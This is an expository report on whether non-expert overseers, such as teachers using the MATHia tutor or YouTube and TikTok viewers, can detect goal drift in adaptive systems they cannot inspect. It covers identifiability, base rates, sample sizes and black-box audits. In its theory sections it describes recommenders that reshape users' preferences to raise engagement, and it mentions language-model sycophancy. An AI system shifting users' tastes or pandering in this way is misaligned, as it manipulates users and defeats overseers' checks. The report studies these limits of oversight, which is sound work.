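# Whether Non-Expert Overseers Can Audit Adaptive AI Systems They Cannot Inspect

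## The overseer, the adaptive system and what drift means

An adaptive system is software that changes what it does for a person in response to data about that person or about its users as a whole. Examples include tutoring programs that pick a student's next algebra problem and recommenders that fill the front page of a video site. Many of the people who supervise such software day to day are lay overseers, people who configure it, monitor it or can override it but have no technical training in it and no access to its internals. A teacher is a lay overseer of the tutoring program in her classroom, as a viewer is of the feed on his phone. Schools, platforms and some lawmakers rely on these people to catch the software when it goes wrong. It is not clear that they can, particularly when each output looks reasonable and the problem is the goal that the outputs together serve.

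### What a teacher and a viewer can see and change

MATHia is a mathematics tutor from the US company Carnegie Learning, which used to sell it as Cognitive Tutor. A school using it chooses a standard course, such as Algebra I, or assembles a custom one. The software checks custom sequences for broken prerequisites. Schools can ignore its warnings, but Ritter and Fancsali, two of the company's employees, report in *MATHia X*, their account of the product, that schools rarely do. During the lesson, the teacher watches a dashboard called LiveLab. According to the company's guide, it shows students as working, idle (after five minutes without activity), in need of monitoring, or at risk. Clicking a name opens that student's completed problems and progress on each skill.

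She can also restart or skip a problem, lock or unlock a module, and move the student to a different point in the course, according to Carnegie Learning's *The Class Details Page in Teacher's Toolkit (2024-2025)*. These actions change where the student is in the sequence, but not the rule MATHia uses to decide that a student has learned a skill. The company could have given teachers more control, as ScootPad does. ScootPad's *Changing Mastery Settings* explains how teachers can set the mastery threshold themselves, for example at five questions per concept and a score of 80%, and its *Managing ELA settings* describes a switch that turns adaptive practice off. MATHia also keeps a much more detailed record than the dashboard shows. Fancsali (2021), in *Carnegie Learning MATHia 2019-2020 DataShop Documentation*, describes research logs that contain the software's estimate of a skill before and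 after each action that changes it.

A YouTube viewer has less information. He sees the videos recommended to him and his own history. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* explains how to mark a video "Not interested", choose "Don't recommend channel", ask for fewer Shorts, remove items from his history or switch the history off. He does not see which candidate videos the system left out, or how much weight it gave his feedback relative to everything else. YouTube says only that such feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations".

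A person overrides a system by replacing or blocking its decision, and the two products allow this to different degrees. When the teacher moves a student to a new unit, the student goes there whatever the software has calculated. Clicking "Not interested" is closer to giving the recommender input than to overriding it. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick describe the buttons as a way for users to correct the recommender's "mistakes", and add that researchers knew relatively little about whether they work or whether users know of them. The viewer's one override as strong as the teacher's is to delete his history and turn it off, but then the homepage stops recommending videos at all.

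Both people have black-box access, meaning they see inputs and outputs but not code, parameters or training data. And they see only some of the inputs, because the recommender also uses other people's data.

### How the software chooses

MATHia divides a course into sections (newer documents call them workspaces), each with a large stock of problems and a short list of skills. The student works through each problem step by step. When she gets a step right, the software raises its mastery estimate for that skill, which is the calculated probability that she has learned it. A mistake or a request for the answer lowers the estimate, as Carnegie Learning's *Understanding Mastery and Concept Builder Workspaces in MATHia* explains. This calculation is called Bayesian knowledge tracing. The student moves on to the next section once the estimate for every skill has passed a threshold. If she uses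 up the maximum number of problems first, often 25, she moves on anyway. Carnegie Learning calls this "promotion", flags it to the teacher and leaves the teacher to cover the topic another way. Ritter and Fancsali put the share of sections that end like this at about 12%.

The estimate leaves out much of what happens in the classroom. The only help it counts is the hints attached to a problem, so it misses the use of a calculator or help from a neighbour. Estimates do not carry over from one section to the next. According to the same account, they can also be badly wrong when a class uses the software irregularly, because students learn and forget between sessions.

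A recommender instead ranks an enormous stock of items for one person at one moment. It uses explicit signals, such as likes, subscriptions, survey answers and "Not interested", and implicit ones, such as what the viewer watched, for how long, and what he skipped. *How YouTube recommendations work* gives a figure of over 80 billion pieces of information every day. The system compares the viewer's record with those of people who have similar habits, predicts how he will respond to each candidate video, and ranks the videos accordingly. YouTube tells creators in *YouTube's Recommendation System* that a video's performance with other viewers also matters. The video now playing is the main signal for what comes next, while the homepage relies mostly on watch history. The viewer's response to each list is added to the data used for the next one.

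### Four sources of drift

What people want from these systems is hard to measure, so the systems optimise a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in its place, such as watch time for satisfaction. A tutor's mastery estimate is similar, although MATHia uses it to decide when to stop and does not try to raise it. Drift is a change in the goal the system's behaviour effectively serves, away from the one its overseer intended.

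What counts as drift depends on who the overseer is. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a blog post by a long-serving member of the company's recommendation team, grants that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says that YouTube does not want to recommend them. A viewer who likes such videos could call their demotion drift, while the company would call it a repair.

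Drift can occur even when the objective stays the same, if the proxy was wrong from the start. As the software gets better at raising the number, its behaviour changes and the gap between the number and the purpose widens. The blog post describes YouTube's history as a series of discoveries that its proxies were wrong. The early site ranked videos by popularity. Later the system relied on clicks, until the company learned in 2011 that people clicked on videos they did not go on to watch. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. It then concluded that watch time included hours people regretted, so it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only time spent on videos rated four or five, and trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers who had not filled in a survey. This account comes from the company itself, which is a reason for some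 caution. Even so, an outside observer who tracked only the view count would have recorded the 2012 correction as a fault.

A system can also become outdated while its code stays the same, because its users or their data change. Machine-learning researchers use "drift" more narrowly, for some of these changes. If X is the information a model uses, such as a student's past answers, and Y is what it has to predict, such as whether the next answer will be right, then P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X). When weaker students join the platform, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) may stay the same, in which case the change is called covariate shift. If students with the same past answers now have a different chance of getting the next one right, P(Y | X) has changed, which is called concept drift. Concept drift is harder to adapt to because P(Y | X) is what the model tries to estimate.

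Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, trained student models on samples of 50,000 assignment records from one school year and tested them on later years, using data from 2019–20 to 2023–24. Every model's predictions got worse over time. Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method MATHia uses, lost about 0.03 of AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest of the newer neural models lost about 0.17. The models were not retrained, and none was guiding students' work during the study, so the figures do not show how much teaching would suffer. A loss of 0.03 would probably be undetectable from a single classroom.

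Users and systems also change each other. YouTube says that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search do. The homepage depends mainly on watch history, so earlier recommendations produce much of the history used for later ones. Creators adapt too, and YouTube advises them to make series, keep titles and thumbnails consistent, and point viewers to the next video. In tutoring, researchers say students are "gaming the system" when they exploit hints and feedback to get through without learning. *From disengagement to re-engagement* lists gaming, boredom and frustration among the states associated with lower learning gains. MATHia's deepest hint generally gives the answer. A student who asks for it at every step lowers the system's estimate of what she knows, but she still moves on to the next section when she reaches the problem limit.

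Finally, the vendor can update the system. Fortune (2026) reported that when ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, formed a joint venture for the app's American business in January 2026, the plan included "retraining" the recommendation algorithm on US data alone. Such an update can shift every user's feed even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

### Noticing, judging, explaining, correcting

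Within days, some American users said their feeds had changed. Asia Financial's *American Users Ditch TikTok US Over Privacy, Censorship Fears* quotes one who said their feed had gone from niche art, philosophy and books to sports, a winter storm and McDonald's hacks, and that it was "really insane how obvious the switch was."

A complaint like this involves four tasks: noticing a change, judging whether it is bad, finding its cause and correcting it. The user did the first two, which are separate because a feed can change for the better or because the viewer's tastes did. People that week variously blamed a new algorithm and political censorship, while TikTok attributed the problems users had reported to a data-centre outage. Four months after the deal, Senator Markey's office wrote that the venture had released little additional information about the retraining, including any timeline,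 so outsiders had no good way to tell whether it had begun when the complaints started. Many users responded to the problem by leaving. Daily uninstalls ran almost 150% above the average of the previous three months, though alarm about the app's privacy policy contributed to the increase.

An overseer can do some of these tasks without the others. A teacher can correct without explaining, for example, by moving a stuck student to another unit without ever learning why the estimate stalled. That helps one student but leaves the rule unchanged. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, which recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system using evidence from many cases. Lay overseers work almost entirely in real time, and to get anything retrained they have to persuade someone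 at the vendor.

When users cannot find out why an algorithm behaves as it does, they often come up with their own explanation. Researchers call these explanations folk theories. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) defines them as socially informed explanations of how an algorithm works that a platform's users believe to be true. Some TikTok users, for instance, report that the "Not Interested" button does not stop the app from showing them similar content. The paper points out that a formal audit might detect an effect that still falls short of what users expect. So a user who says the button does nothing could be wrong about how it works but still be right that it doesn't do enough.

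An audit here means a systematic check of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act, describes the usual procedure, in which auditors choose a question and then design user profiles and sequences of actions to answer it. They cannot inspect the recommender's internal workings, so they rely on how it behaves. An ordinary user cannot inspect them either, and also lacks the auditors' control, with only one account, one history and no second feed for comparison.

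### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to act. A hit is a real problem that she reports, and a miss is one that she lets pass. A false alarm is a sound output that she reports as a problem. The hit rate H is the share of real problems that she reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that she reports as problems.

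H means little alone, since someone who complains about everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory therefore splits performance in two:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), which measures how well the overseer tells bad outputs from good ones;
- the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which measures how readily she complains (a negative value means readily).

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which reports an experiment with language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%, which give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.3. An overseer with the same sensitivity but no bias toward accepting or rejecting would catch about 86% of the errors and wrongly reject about 14% of the sound outputs. Because a suspicious overseer can get a hit by chance, the paper also counts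 "right-reason hits", in which the overseer names the criterion that the output violated.

The reliability of an overseer's reports also depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which something is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher reviews 1,000 decisions by a tutor, that 20 of them are faulty, and that she catches 80% of the faults and wrongly objects to 10% of the rest. She makes 16 correct reports and 98 false ones, so about one in seven is correct. If 200 decisions had been faulty, she would have made 160 correct reports and 80 false ones with the same skill. When drift is rare, most reports from even an able overseer are false, which gives whoever receives them some reason to stop reading them.

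The overseer also needs cues that she can detect. Gaube and colleagues make this their first precondition for monitoring, and observe that some signals emerge only in aggregate. For example, a teacher with thirty students cannot see a shift that shows up only across thousands of students.

### Approving, watching and knowing the subject

The arithmetic above assumes that the overseer looks at every output. This holds when every output needs her approval, as when a radiologist has to sign each report that an AI tool drafts. It may not hold when she only monitors the system and can intervene. MATHia, for example, gives a whole class their next problems at once without waiting for approval, and YouTube fills the homepage in the same way. An overseer who monitors such a system can miss a fault by misjudging it or by looking elsewhere, and people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring,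 as Gaube and colleagues note. Overseers who must approve each output face other problems, such as productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds mixed results overall in research on human oversight, with some clear cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

A product can move people from one position towards the other. Carnegie Learning's newer Clear Learning Center lets teachers preview MATHia workspaces and assign them one by one, so the teacher picks the topic.

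In this report, "non-expert" means lacking expertise in the algorithm. A teacher who could not say what a parameter is may still judge the teaching better than the vendor can. Carnegie Learning concedes something similar when it hands a promoted student back to her because the tutor's approach is probably not working. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018) examined logs from a large trial of the algebra tutor and found evidence that teachers moved students on before mastery to let those who had fallen behind catch up, to get past material that was too easy, and to cover topics before a state exam. A teacher's override may be wrong, but she can consider the exam date, which the mastery estimate leaves out. A YouTube viewer's expertise is narrower. He knows whether he thought the hours he watched were well spent, and YouTube asks him for star ratings because watch time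 does not show this.

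## Theory: what can be inferred from behaviour alone

### Two goals with the same recommendations

Suppose a video site could use either of two recommenders. One ranks videos by how satisfied it predicts the viewer will be, the other by how long it predicts he will watch. The candidates, with invented predictions, are a baking lesson (14 minutes of viewing, 4.6 stars out of five), a match report (9 minutes, 4.1 stars) and a film trailer (2 minutes, 3.2 stars). Both recommenders put the lesson first and the trailer last, so the viewer sees the same page whichever one is running. This will continue as long as the videos people watch longest are also the ones they like best.

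More evenings like this one tell him nothing further. By Bayes' rule, his odds on watch time against satisfaction, after he has seen some recommendations, are

odds after = odds before × P(recommendations | watch time) / P(recommendations | satisfaction).

If both objectives lead to the same recommendations, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. This is the identification problem, in which an observer cannot tell which of two objectives a system is following because they agree on every case he has seen.

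The overseer learns something only when the objectives disagree. Suppose the candidates also include a compilation of car crashes that he would watch for 25 minutes and rate at 2.4 stars. The watch-time recommender would put it first and the satisfaction recommender last. Finding it at the top of the page is evidence for watch time, but how strong depends on how often a satisfaction recommender would put it there by mistake. If a watch-time recommender puts it first 90% of the time and a satisfaction recommender 10%, this result is 9 times as likely under the watch-time recommender. If the satisfaction recommender predicts badly and puts it first 45% of the time, the result is only twice as likely. So an overseer who doesn't know how well the system predicts will struggle to tell a wrong goal from a poor prediction.

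Computer scientists face a version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward function (the score it acts to maximise) from its actions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of ambiguity. First, a reward function that gives every action the same score is consistent with any behaviour. Second, rescaling the scores leaves behaviour unchanged. Third, two substantively different reward functions can both make the observed behaviour optimal, as with the two recommenders. An overseer can ignore rescaling because it will not change the system's future behaviour. Substantively different reward functions are more worrying because they may produce different behaviour as soon as the cases change.

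More data may not be enough to identify an agent's reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant after seeing the agent act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different weights on future rewards. Their result covers agents with entropy regularisation, which means that the agent's objective also rewards some randomness in its choices.

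What helps, then, is variety in the conditions, which an auditor can create and a viewer with one account mostly cannot.

These results also depend on a rule linking rewards to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is mainly about inferring people's wants from their behaviour, shows how far behaviour can depart from the standard rules before the inferred reward is wrong. The crash compilation is a small example of this problem, because a viewer who assumes that the recommender predicts perfectly will read each of its mistakes as a preference for long videos.

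### Three right answers

In tutoring, the hidden fault may be a wrong number inside the software, with the goal still intact. MATHia's Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill as either learned or unlearned. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of the field, gives four parameters for each skill in the standard model:

- the prior, P(L), which is the probability that the student knew the skill before starting;
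- the learning rate, T, which is the probability that she learns it at each opportunity to practise;
- the slip rate, S, which is the probability that she gets a step wrong although she knows the skill;
- the guess rate, G, which is the probability that she gets it right although she doesn't.

After each answer, the software revises its estimate by Bayes' rule:

P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

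P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

Take a prior of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, which is what blind guessing achieves on a question with five options. After one right answer, P(L | right) is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.69. Now suppose the questions actually have two options, so that the true guess rate is 0.5. The same answer then justifies only 0.49. The gap persists as the student continues:

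| Right answers in a row | Estimate with a guess rate of 0.2 | Estimate with a guess rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

If the threshold for mastery is 0.95, software that uses a rate of 0.2 moves the student on after three right answers. With the correct rate, the student would have needed six. About 19% of students who start with three right answers have not learned the skill, while the software's rate implies under 2%. The teacher sees "mastered" in every case, and each decision looks reasonable to her because she would expect three right answers in a row from a student who knows the material.

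A vendor can do better, because it has the answers of thousands of students. With a guess rate of 0.2, about 24% of students should answer the first three questions correctly, and with a guess rate of 0.5, about 33% should. That difference is obvious in a large log, but in a class of 30 it means seven students or ten, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Vendors can estimate the learning, guess and slip rates from old records, a method described in *pyBKT* (2021), which presents a free software library for knowledge tracing. But an estimate from last year's records will be wrong if the company has since replaced typed answers with two-option questions.

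Researchers have disagreed about how much can be inferred from even the full record. In 2007, two researchers reported that different parameter values in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing could produce the same predictions of performance while implying different things about what students know. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* explains this by showing that the model has four parameters but its solution is an exponential curve with only three. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) uses an existing result about models of this type to argue that this was not an identifiability problem.

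The disagreement makes more sense once class averages are distinguished from individual students' sequences of answers. Consider two settings with the slip and learning rates above, one with a prior of 0.3 and a guess rate of 0.2, the other with a prior of about 0.18 and a guess rate of 0.3. Both predict that 41% of students will get the first question right, and they predict the same average on every later question. Yet after a student gets three answers right, the estimated probability that the student has learned the skill is 0.98 under the first setting and 0.91 under the second. The predicted share of students who get the first three questions right also differs, at 24% and 18%, so someone who has each student's sequence of answers can tell the settings apart, but a teacher who sees only the class average cannot, no matter how many questions she follows.

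*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) notes that the model, as usually applied, also uses the same probabilities for every student. If some students guess better than others, identical records will reflect different amounts of knowledge. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, show that knowledge tracing can treat groups of students inequitably when its assumptions about learning are wrong. They find the same weakness in the simpler rule of waiting for a fixed number of right answers in a row.

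Forgetting is harder still to infer from ordinary use. The calculation above leaves out the forgetting probability, which *StanBKT* lists among the model's parameters. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reports that researchers could recover a forgetting parameter exactly from inputs they designed for that purpose, but that the estimate degenerated on observational data. Cao and colleagues found something similar for rewards. This suggests that a teacher who wants to know whether a skill marked "mastered" is retained should set a test at a time she chooses.

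### How many students the teacher would have to check

Suppose she picks students whom the software has marked as having mastered a skill, tests them herself, and calculates the share who don't know it. This share is the false mastery rate. Suppose also that it has been 5%, which she accepts. She wants an 80% chance of noticing if it rises, and at most a 5% chance of concluding that it has risen when it hasn't.

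NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, derives the number of checks from the normal approximation. For a one-sided test of an old rate p₀ against a new rate p₁, it is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

For a rise from 5% to 15%, this gives (0.358 + 0.301)² / 0.1² = 43.4, so she needs 44 checks. For a rise from 5% to 7%, it gives (0.358 + 0.215)² / 0.02², or about 822. The approximation slightly underestimates the number of checks needed when samples are small, and an exact calculation for the first case gives 52 instead of 44.

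A class of 30 falls short of even the smaller number. If the teacher checks every student once on one skill, she should expect 1.5 failures at the old rate. To keep her false alarm rate under 5%, she can raise an alarm only at five or more failures. She will see that many only about 48% of the time if the true rate has tripled to 15%, and less than 6% of the time if it has risen to 7%.

She could check the same class on further skills. Two rounds would give her 60 checks, enough to detect the large rise, but the small one would take 28 rounds. She would probably need even more, because a student the software misjudges on one skill is more likely to be misjudged on the next, so repeated checks on the same 30 students give her less information than checks on new ones.

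The formula also assumes that her check is always right. If she asks a single question, and students slip and guess at the rates of 0.1 and 0.2 used earlier, then 13.5% of "mastered" students will fail it when the false mastery rate is 5%, and 20.5% when it is 15%. The gap between the two failure rates shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, and both rates are higher, so she needs about 166 checks instead of 44. A longer test would reduce that number but take more lesson time.

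The teacher also can't keep testing every week until something turns up. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated weekly over a 36-week school year, has an 84% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the weeks are independent. A vendor with a hundred thousand students could run the 822 checks in a morning. For small shifts, the teacher's difficulty is mostly that she has too few students, and being an expert in the algorithm wouldn't change that.

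### When the system changes the people who judge it

In the examples so far, the students and viewers stayed the same while the overseer collected evidence. But a recommender can change what its users like, and when it does, their reactions are a poor test of it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. It can drive away unpredictable users, which is a covariate shift, or change what the remaining users click on, which is concept drift.

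To study this, the researchers simulated a news site with several types of user. At each step, the program draws a user, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Users of that type then become more interested in the top article's topic, and their loyalty to the site rises or falls with how much they liked the article. The researchers compared a small neural network trained in the ordinary way with networks trained by a population method, in which 20 copies run in parallel and the best-performing copies overwrite the worst every ten steps. The population method reached higher accuracy sooner. It also changed the user base and users' interests faster, and changed interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. The extra shift under the population method appeared only in systems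 with more than 60% accuracy, so tests of weaker recommenders would not have revealed it.

The researchers wrote the shifting interests into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real news sites change their readers this much. The simulation is useful for comparing the two training methods, which used the same measure of performance. Changing the method alone made the simulated readers' interests shift more.

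A simpler test in the same paper shows the mechanism more clearly. A program repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which earns half a point more now but loses a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the program's objective to count only the current turn, so it should always take the half point. It did so under ordinary training, but under population training it often gave up the half point for the later reward, although nobody had changed its objective. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, largely fixed the problem in this test but did not work well on the simulated news site. An overseer who knew the official objective, and knew that it had not changed, could still have mispredicted the system's behaviour.

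In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes are positions on a circle and who gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximises engagement at the current step, with one that maximises it over a long horizon. They also trained a third, with a long horizon and a penalty for shifting users' tastes away from what they would otherwise have been.

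They scored each recommender's choices three ways: by users' tastes at that moment, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations are a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
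| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty is the best of the three when judged by users' current tastes, but the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value by the tastes they started with. Asking these users whether they were satisfied would not have revealed the problem, because they would have answered according to the tastes the recommender had given them.

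Carroll and colleagues also tried to estimate the shifts from the lists a platform showed and the items people chose, which is the kind of data a platform has. Their model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score on the three measures, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

Again, all the users were simulated. The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would have an incentive to shift users' preferences, and their method needs a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. They say nobody had yet measured how much of this kind of manipulative influence occurs in practice. The study therefore shows that engagement and satisfaction could both mislead an overseer, but not how often they do.

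The comparison with random recommendations also shows that a viewer can't observe who he would have become without the feed, although he can remember roughly what he used to watch. Researchers who clone his account can compare two feeds, but they can't observe the same viewer under both. A teacher is in a somewhat better position, because an AI tutor is supposed to change its students and she can find out in other ways whether they have learned algebra.

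### What auditors gain from looking inside

Auditors could address what behaviour leaves open by looking at the system itself, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious auditors need to. They distinguish black-box access from white-box and outside-the-box access. White-box access lets an auditor examine and modify the model's internals, while outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

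They argue mainly that a system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter. A failed test reveals a fault, but if every test passes, the auditor has learned little about the inputs he didn't try, unless he makes assumptions about how the system behaves between them. They also argue that black-box tests make faults hard to trace, since an auditor can't separate a model from the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the tests can fix the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

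Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to the views of the person using it. An auditor without internal access can ask questions while posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. If they match, the model may still pander on some question he didn't ask. With internal access, he could check whether the model's internal representations contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, he has much stronger evidence that it will not pander in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that the tools for such checks are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

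Most of their evidence comes from language and image models. A knowledge-tracing tutor has four numbers per skill, and anyone allowed to read them could see that the guess rate was 0.2. But to know that 0.2 was wrong, they would also need to know something about the students or the questions. A teacher who noticed that every question had two options might spot the error before an engineer did.

Internal documents are sometimes the only source for what a system optimises. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recall that around 2017 one of the objectives in Facebook's news feed gave reactions, such as the angry-face emoji, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until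 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. A user might well have noticed that his feed had become angrier, but he could not have worked out the weighting from that, or known whether the ranking, his friends or the news was responsible.

### Measuring results independently

Cen and Alur nevertheless put black-box access first. An auditor who reads the training data or the objective knows what went into the system, but the same data and objective can produce many models that behave differently. This is the reverse of the identification problem, in which several goals can produce the same behaviour. Only tests on the finished model are evidence about the one that people use. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as a minimum that auditors will sometimes need to supplement, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two titles might suggest.

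They treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor turns a requirement into a quantity g that must not exceed zero, then tests whether the evidence is strong enough to conclude that g exceeds zero. For the tutor, g could be the share of "mastered" students who fail a separate test, minus 5%. The auditor can estimate g from a sample of students without knowing how the algorithm works. Their main example is a New York City law on hiring software, which requires audits of how often the software selects people from different groups. Because the law concerns outcomes, they see no clear need for more than black-box access once the auditor knows which population to test.

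This gives lay overseers a reply to Casper and colleagues. Overseers can detect harm without seeing inside a system, provided they measure the outcome independently of it. A teacher could do this with a written test that the vendor neither set nor marked. With enough students, the test would have revealed the wrong guess rate, because it does not use the software's estimate.

An independent check is harder to arrange for a recommender. YouTube's star ratings began as a check on watch time, but they now feed into the ranking and so are partly a target themselves. A viewer could instead write down what he wants from the site and compare his feed with the list a month later. This crudely scores the recommender by his starting tastes, so he would also count a welcome new interest as a fault.

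The reply is also limited by the auditor's default assumption. If an auditor presumes that a system is sound until the evidence shows otherwise, whoever holds the data has little reason to share it, as Cen and Alur point out about the New York law. With 30 students, the teacher will usually fail to reject that presumption even when the rate of false mastery has tripled. If the auditor instead presumed the system unsound, the vendor would have to show that the rate was below 5%, and it has enough students to do so.

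Even a clear test result reveals little about its cause. Suppose that 15% of the students marked "mastered" now fail the teacher's test. This could happen because the guess rate is too low, because students are getting answers from their neighbours, or because they forget the material before the test. It could also happen because the vendor lowered the threshold so that classes finish the course on time, which would be a change of goal. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions and do not necessarily show how to correct a fault. A change of goal can also go unnoticed. If the vendor lowers the threshold during an easy unit that most students have truly learned, the test results may barely change, and the harm will appear later.

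For some decisions the cause of an error doesn't matter. A teacher who knows that "mastered" is wrong 15% of the time can give students with that label more practice tomorrow, and teachers already override their software on less evidence. The cause matters when she has to decide whether to trust the next unit or what to ask the vendor to change. She can then narrow it down by checking cases where the possible causes would produce different results. If two-option questions are the cause, false mastery should be much lower on skills where students type their answers. If the cause is a lowered mastery threshold, false mastery should be higher on both kinds of question. Distinguishing the two takes at least a few dozen more checks, and she would have to suspect the threshold before she thought to compare them.

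## Controlled experiments on monitoring and explanations

The most direct test of a lay overseer would be to secretly change what a working adaptive system optimises halfway through the experiment and time how long she takes to notice. No published experiment appears to have done this. In the closest ones, researchers swapped the underlying model without warning, changed how often the system was right, or gave it a hidden aim from the start. In each case they knew what they had changed, so they could count what people missed.

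### An unannounced change of model

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) recruited 252 people online to identify sitters in American Civil War photographs. In each of eight trials, a face-recognition program returned a ranked list of photographs resembling a portrait, and the participant looked for other pictures of the same person. The program used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021. The researchers picked the model at random for each trial and didn't tell participants which it was. From the second trial on, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous trial.

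The old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20, and in a benchmark the new model found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one. The comparison screen showed participants the number of results from both trials. Yet they said the model had changed 57% of the time when it had and 62% of the time when it had not. The resulting d′ of about −0.12 means they could not tell a changed model from an unchanged one. Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at spotting changes than continuity, but the two rates suggest only that people leaned towards answering "different". Nearly every trial used a new portrait, so the results would have looked different even if the model had not changed.

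In each trial, participants also rated the model's accuracy on a scale from −100 to 100. The new model averaged 34 and the old one 18, a difference far too large to be due to chance over 2,016 trials. But the reported test statistic implies a difference of only about 0.27 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly normal, a trial with the new model would be rated higher than one with the old model about 58% of the time. A company that pooled the ratings would have easily detected the change, but a participant with eight trials had little chance of noticing it.

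The experiment made the participants' task easier in one respect, because the researchers asked them after each trial whether something had changed, and YouTube viewers don't get that prompt. It also didn't measure how long participants took to notice a change, because they compared each trial only with the one before.

In a second study, ten regular users of the website on which the task was modelled were told about the new model and could switch between it and the old one for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. Their explanations of how the models worked conflicted. One user suspected that the new model read text on the photographs, and another thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time and the old one returned more results. These users still had no reliable account of the change, even though they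 knew about it and could compare the two models.

### When the advice gets worse

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with an AI's help over 30 trials. For one group, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. The share of good final moves in this group was 69.6% in the ten trials before the drop, 20.8% in the next five, and 32.8% in the last five. The moves players chose before seeing the advice did not worsen as much, so the bad advice caused the decline.

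A player who followed every suggestion after the drop would have made good moves about 20% of the time, close to these players' rate just after it. Their later improvement suggests that some began to discount the advice. Still, of the 48 players who had done well enough before the drop to give a usable baseline, only about four got back to 90% of their earlier level within the ten trials. Liu measured the quality of moves, not whether players noticed that the advice was bad. A player who noticed might still have had no better move to offer.

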